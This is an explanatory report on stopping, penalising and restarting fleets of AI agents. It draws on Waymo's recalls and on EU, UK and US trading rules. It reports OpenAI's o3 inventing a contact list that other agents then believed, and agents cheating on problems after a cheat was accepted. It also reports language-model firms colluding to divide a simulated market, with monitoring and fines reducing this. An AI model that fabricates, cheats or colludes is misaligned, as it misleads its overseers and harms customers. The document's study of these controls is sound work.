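A false belief can be hard to remove, as a 2025 episode in the AI Village shows. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared a group chat and had the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts that the group had supposedly compiled. The organisers reported that the other agents went along with the claim until all of them believed it, which wasted more than eight hours. This was at least four days of work, because the agents ran for about two hours each weekday at the time.

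According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline whose narrative is an AI-written summary, several users told the agents on day 63 of the project that the list did not exist, but the agents kept searching for the file. On day 73, a staff member was still correcting a related memory of sign-up responses that had supposedly been lost. He said one agent had made it up "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

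A correction in the chat adds a new claim but leaves the old one in every agent's notes, which the agent rereads at the start of the next session. To remove the false belief, the organisers would have had to edit each agent's memory or restore a version from before an agent invented it. Excluding the agent that started it would not have been enough. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months, but by then its claims had long been in other agents' records. The organisers' retired agents can also return with their memories intact, including any false beliefs that remain in them.

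Vaid's results are more encouraging about fresh starts. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, 39% cheated on the next problem if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted, against 32% otherwise. When the same conversation continued, the figures were 70% and 32%. Starting a new conversation seems to remove most of a bad habit, as long as the notes don't describe it. A false fact could still reach the new agent, because agents record facts in their notes. If shared memory stored the source of every claim, the operator could delete everything that came from a faulty agent.

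The AI Village is a single uncontrolled case with models that are now old. Its organisers wrote that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. However, a false claim that an agent picked up from an internet hoax could spread in the same way.

### Do penalties keep agents in line?

Removing an agent means losing any useful work it does, so an operator might prefer to penalise it and let it continue. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a simulated market with two firms and two products. A separate language-model agent ran each firm and chose how much of each product to make. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one product.

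The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. The first had no ban on collusion, the second put a written ban in the agents' prompts, and the third used ordinary software to monitor the market and impose penalties.

| | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
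| Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban barely helped on average. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score in all six model combinations. Using two different models instead of one did not reliably reduce collusion.

A firm first received a warning and then fines that rose from 35% to 75% and 100% of a round's profit. The last resort was suspension, for example for five rounds. The idea is that colluding should not pay:

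**chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding**

If colluding brings in an extra $300 and leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must be at least $600 to offset the gain. Across the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 suspension requests because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

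Firms could also recover their good standing. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that reduced a fine, but firms got no relief while a market remained too concentrated (the threshold corresponds to one firm making about 77% of a product). This is a useful model for restarting stopped agents, because it makes an agent's return depend on its behaviour as well as on how much time has passed.

The experiment provides more evidence about fines than about exclusion because there were so few suspensions. The researchers also based the penalties on some of the same measures of market division they used to score the results, so agents might have learned to keep those measures low while limiting competition in other ways. Total profits did fall by about 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

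Sanctions failed in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, where the typical offender committed another crime within an hour. One possible reason for the difference is that the firms' agents were instructed to maximise profit, so a fine worked directly against that goal. An agent with no stake in money has no reason to avoid a fine. For such agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest restrictions such as cutting off their communication, shared memory or tools.

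They also propose three levels of exclusion: confining an agent to low-value or sandboxed dealings, removing it for a fixed period, or barring it for good. All three fail if a developer can change the agent slightly and launch it under a new name. An operator can prevent this in its own fleet by attaching sanctions to the owner's account, but nobody has settled how different an agent must be to count as new.

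### What to check before a restart

The first requirement is a cause, and the operator can confirm one by replaying the recorded event without it, as with the false headline discussed earlier. It then replays the event with the fix in place. One clean replay proves little, because agents don't always make the same decision twice. If an unfixed fault shows up in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n trials is

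**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The table gives the number of trials after which an unfixed fault would have shown itself with 95% probability.

| How often the fault appears | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The replays should include variations, such as a different company, a differently worded headline or a faster fall in price. Otherwise the fix may work only on the event that prompted it.

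Next, the operator releases a small group under tighter limits. The same table shows how long the group has to run. If the fault appears about once in 1,000 agent-hours, fifty agents need to run for about 60 hours. After ten hours, there would be a 61% chance of not seeing the fault even if the fix hadn't worked.

A fault that appears only in a large group of agents won't show up when a small group is restarted. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 100 DeepSeek agents rarely turned a false headline into a flash crash, but 200 usually did. An operator that restarted 100 agents, saw no trouble and then doubled the number would have gone from rare crashes to frequent ones in one step. Operators should therefore test the full fleet in simulation first, then increase the number of live agents gradually. Relaxing one limit at a time also helps, because if trouble returns, the operator knows which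 change to reverse.

If a thousand agents restart at the same moment with the same backlog, they may all act at once. Random start times and discarding old orders help prevent this, and exchanges reopen with an auction for the same reason. The operator should also wait for its reviewers to clear their queue before restarting agents, or the reviewers will have no time for new problems.

### Waymo's return to the freeways

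Waymo's freeway service is one of the few cases where the public can follow a fleet through several stops and restarts. The source for events up to June is the company's own account to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The source for those in November is Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
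|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day, Waymo restricts freeway driving again until it can find and address the causes. |
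| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software. |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways. |
| 29 June | All driverless vehicles have the update. |
| 29 July | Freeway rides reopen in Phoenix. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. |

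Waymo stopped only the activity that had gone wrong. During the November ban, its cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It also paused freeway rides outside California, where the ban did not apply. The wider pause made sense because the cars share software, so the same fault could have appeared in any of the five areas with freeway service listed in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

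The June update addressed the causes Waymo had identified. In some cases the cars had failed to recognise a construction zone, and in others they had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. After the update, the cars recognised these zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned construction and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that entered a zone.

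Waymo also returned to freeways gradually. Its cars had been back on freeways for about a month before freeway rides reopened in Phoenix, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that customers had to join an "interest list" and wait for approval. Other cities were to follow "soon".

Yet California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded in November that the earlier measures had not fixed the problem. One explanation is that each fix was aimed at the previous incident. The April measures concerned closures that the cars should have known about, the May incidents involved cars driving between cones into closed lanes, and the November incident involved a police traffic break. Waymo's report to the regulator lists the changes it made but no test results, though the company may have tested many variations.

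The fault was also rare, which makes a staged return less informative. The April and May incidents in the report involved only about a dozen cars in a fleet of 3,871. A limited group of customers could easily ride for weeks without meeting the conditions that trigger the fault, so an August without incidents would not have shown that the fix worked. Staging mainly limits the damage if the fix fails. To find out whether the fix works, an operator has to create the dangerous situation on purpose, for instance on a test track with cones and a police car.

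Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company had already sent out an update for the hand-signal problem but was still working on the freeway one. Before freeways reopen to Waymo in California, the state wants evidence that the cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This test is broader than replaying the incidents, and the state has set no date for completing it.

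An operator sometimes resumes before it has a permanent fix by keeping its agents out of the conditions that cause the fault. Waymo did this with flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in all affected vehicles, while NHTSA still listed the final remedy as under development. Such limits work only if the operator recognises the conditions in time, and Waymo's cars still got stuck in the November flooding in San Francisco.

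## Who can order an intervention, and what does the law require?

An operator can stop its own agents, and a platform can stop the agents that work through it, but nobody can stop every agent on the open internet. Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU and Britain must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, and US brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits. These rules predate trading agents built on language models but apply to many of them. No financial rule appears to require an operator to use several different models.

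### Who can see the problem, and who can stop it?

The answer depends on how much authority the agents have in common. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Who can see agents acting together | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The operator | The operator |
| Several organisations share a platform and its rules | The platform | The platform, or each organisation for its own agents |
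| Nobody governs the whole | Nobody | Each organisation, for its own agents only |

An operator can misjudge which setting it is in. If customers use their own agents to deal with a company's customer-service agents, the company controls only one side of the conversation, but it may think it controls the whole system because it runs all of its own agents.

On a shared platform, each organisation can monitor its own agents perfectly and still miss a pattern that emerges across all of them. Suppose one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, and many shopping agents switch their owners to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then does the same. Each agent is doing what its owner wants. Reid and colleagues suggest that the platform should watch for such mass switching and respond with delays, rate limits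 or a pause. The platform can do this only if its members have agreed to the rules. Those rules should also require members to report incidents and share monitoring data.

In the open setting, it can be hard even to tell how many people run the agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Blocking one agent may do little, because its owner can continue with the others.

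No single operator can halt a fault that spreads through services many organisations share, such as a public directory of software tools. Reid and colleagues point out that a halt would have to work across several platforms, whose operators have no forum for acting together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if shutting down a shared service harmed others.

### Why the first firm to stop may lose

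Suppose two brokers run fleets that each need to sell $10 million of the same shares, and selling that much at once lowers the price by 4%. If both fleets sell together, the price falls by 8%, and they sell at an average of 4% below the starting price. If only one pauses, it has to sell after the other, while the price falls from 4% to 8% below the starting price. If both pause and then sell slowly, assume they lose only 1%.

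| Average loss for this broker's customers | The other fleet pauses | The other fleet sells |
|---|---|---|
| This fleet pauses | 1% | 6% |
| This fleet sells | 2% | 4% |

Both brokers do best if both pause, but a broker that pauses alone does worst. If r is the probability that the other fleet pauses, pausing is the better choice when

**r + 6(1 − r) < 2r + 4(1 − r)**

This holds only if r is above two thirds, so a broker that is unsure about its rival will keep selling, even though both would gain if they paused together. A halt by the exchange solves the problem because neither broker has to trust the other.

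The example assumes that customers have to sell and that the price does not recover in the meantime. If the price does recover, the fleet that paused may do better, as investors who held their shares did in the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. The broker doesn't know at the time whether the price will recover.

Firms can have even less reason to stop their agents when the harm falls on someone else. If several sellers' agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement, the sellers profit and their customers pay. Reid and colleagues conclude that a platform must require controls against collusion. They make a similar point about shared resources, where a firm that tells its agents to hold back soon loses out to firms that don't.

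### What EU law requires of automated traders

The most detailed binding rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The main duties are:

| Control | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue, including clients' orders |
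| Checks before trading | Block orders beyond set prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages sent |
| Limit on repetition | Switch a system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader in charge and an independent risk-control function watch all algorithmic trading |
| Alerts | Generate them within five seconds of the event |
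| Shutdown | Be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and test the arrangements every year |

The limit on repetition might have stopped Knight Capital's router, which kept sending orders it had already filled. The rules also make a block harder to override than the warning Citigroup's trader dismissed. A firm may let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

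The five-second deadline applies to the alert, and the firm must then act "as soon as possible". The regulation does not specify how large an anomaly has to be before a firm must cancel its orders, so the firm has to judge false alarms and costs for itself. Cancelling orders doesn't stop agents from sending new ones. To do that, the firm also needs to shut down the agents or block their connection.

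Trading firms must be able to identify the algorithm and the client behind every order. The operator of a fleet that runs on one model would need to record more than the model's name, since thousands of agents may share it. If the operator also logs each agent's owner, settings and software version, it can stop the faulty agents without stopping the rest.

A legal duty does not guarantee that the controls work. The regulation was already in force in Britain when Citigroup's London desk placed its mistaken order in 2022.

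The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* requires trading venues, such as exchanges, to monitor their members' orders individually and in aggregate, and to look for concentrations that could disrupt the market. They must also limit the flow of orders, and their alerts are subject to the same five-second deadline. An exchange can therefore notice when several brokers' fleets sell together on its own market, but it can't tell from the orders whether the agents share a model.

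### The US market access rule

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including when they pass on customers' orders. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside price or size limits, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer or to the company that made the model. The chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule. The SEC's penalty against Knight Capital was its first under this rule.

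Unlike the EU regulation, the US rule sets no deadline for alerts and does not specifically require a kill switch. It also does little about a fleet whose agents belong to many customers, because each order can be within its customer's limit no matter how much the agents sell in total.

### Do these rules cover language-model agents?

Neither rule mentions or exempts AI. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides, for example, whether, when or how much to trade, with little or no human intervention. A language-model agent that places its own orders fits this definition. An agent that only researches shares does not, and one that asks a person to approve every order may not either. The US rule applies to orders that pass through the broker's market connection, whatever software produced them.

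The gaps mostly concern who has to comply. A retail customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is not an investment firm and has no duty to install a kill switch. It is less clear whether an EU broker counts as trading by algorithm when only its customers use agents. The DX Terminal Pro fleet traded memecoins directly on a blockchain, so there was no broker for these duties to apply to. Neither rule covers coding agents or robotaxis.

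### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, along with AI in certain regulated products. A fleet of agents that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk. Securities trading and ordinary programming are not on the list, and driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval law.

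These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the operators or developers of any agent fleet.

Even once the article applies, it will be easier to use for a single system than for a fleet. It requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, but it doesn't limit how many agents one person can oversee. An overseer with a separate stop button for each of 1,000 agents could still be far too slow to stop them all.

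### What officials have proposed

Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. Calculations of reviewers' workload support her view. She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary.

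Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She treated this as a question for research, including the simulations in Project Logos, and did not say who would operate such a switch. To stop only AI agents, an exchange would first need to know which orders came from them. Removing them could also remove some of the buyers. The DX fleet, for example, traded in both directions most of the time.

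In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that AI in financial markets did not yet pose a systemic risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank became worried, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators. That may work for a growing risk, but it is too slow for a sell-off that lasts minutes. By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

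The whole committee took a cautious position the same month. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. But the committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. It wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority. It also found no settled answer on who should compensate a customer when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Some financial institutions have already restricted access to customer accounts by other companies' agents, an intervention that needs no new law.

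The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the G20 and other major financial centres, has chosen to issue guidance. In June it consulted on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The practices, which it published in October, cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026) describes them as steps that institutions "should consider". They become binding only if national authorities turn them into rules.

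In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about AI agents on registered brokerages. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the questions concerned "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior", which the market access rule barely addresses. The letter puts pressure on the SEC but creates no duties for brokers. The same paper cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure combines the two, so it does not show how many banks had no kill switch.

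### Should regulators require different models?

None of the rules above requires an operator to use more than one model or limits the share of a market that may depend on a single model.

The best argument for a mandate is that brokers don't bear all the harm when their agents fail. Each broker has good reason to choose the most capable model, but if they all choose the same one, a single faulty update can disrupt them all at once, and investors who never used an agent may lose money too. Broker agents already rely heavily on Claude, so the market is unlikely to correct this by itself. An operator that already runs a second model can also move its agents more quickly when the first one fails.

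The most obvious objections are the cost of running extra models and the mistakes of weaker ones. Suppose the best model makes a mistake in 10% of decisions and the next best in 15%. Moving half the fleet to the second model raises the average to 12.5%, or 25 extra mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. Those mistakes affect customers every day, while the benefit comes mainly on the rare days when one model fails and the others don't make the same mistake.

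If the rule relied on labels, a company could easily evade it by buying the same model from two resellers or using two lightly modified versions of it. If the rule counted agents, an operator could put the second model on accounts that rarely trade. Counting money or orders instead of agents would close that loophole, and testing whether the models make the same mistakes would help with the other two, but both require much more supervision.

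A rule for individual firms could even make the whole market less diverse. Suppose four brokers of equal size each use a different model, and a regulator then requires every broker to use at least two. If all four choose the two best models, A and B, and split their agents equally, the result is:

| | Agents affected if model A fails | Brokers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 25% | 1 of 4 |
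| After the rule | 50% | 4 of 4 |

Each broker now has a backup, but a fault in model A affects twice as many agents as before. A market-wide cap would avoid this, but someone would have to tell customers they could not use the model they wanted.

A regulator would also need to know which models each organisation uses. Reid and colleagues note that organisations on a shared platform can't see which models the others use unless the platform's rules require disclosure. Mandatory disclosure would therefore be a sensible first step and would cost far less than making firms change models. Regulators could also set rules for trigger levels and timing, as Germany did for solar inverters, since the simulated evidence for those measures is stronger.
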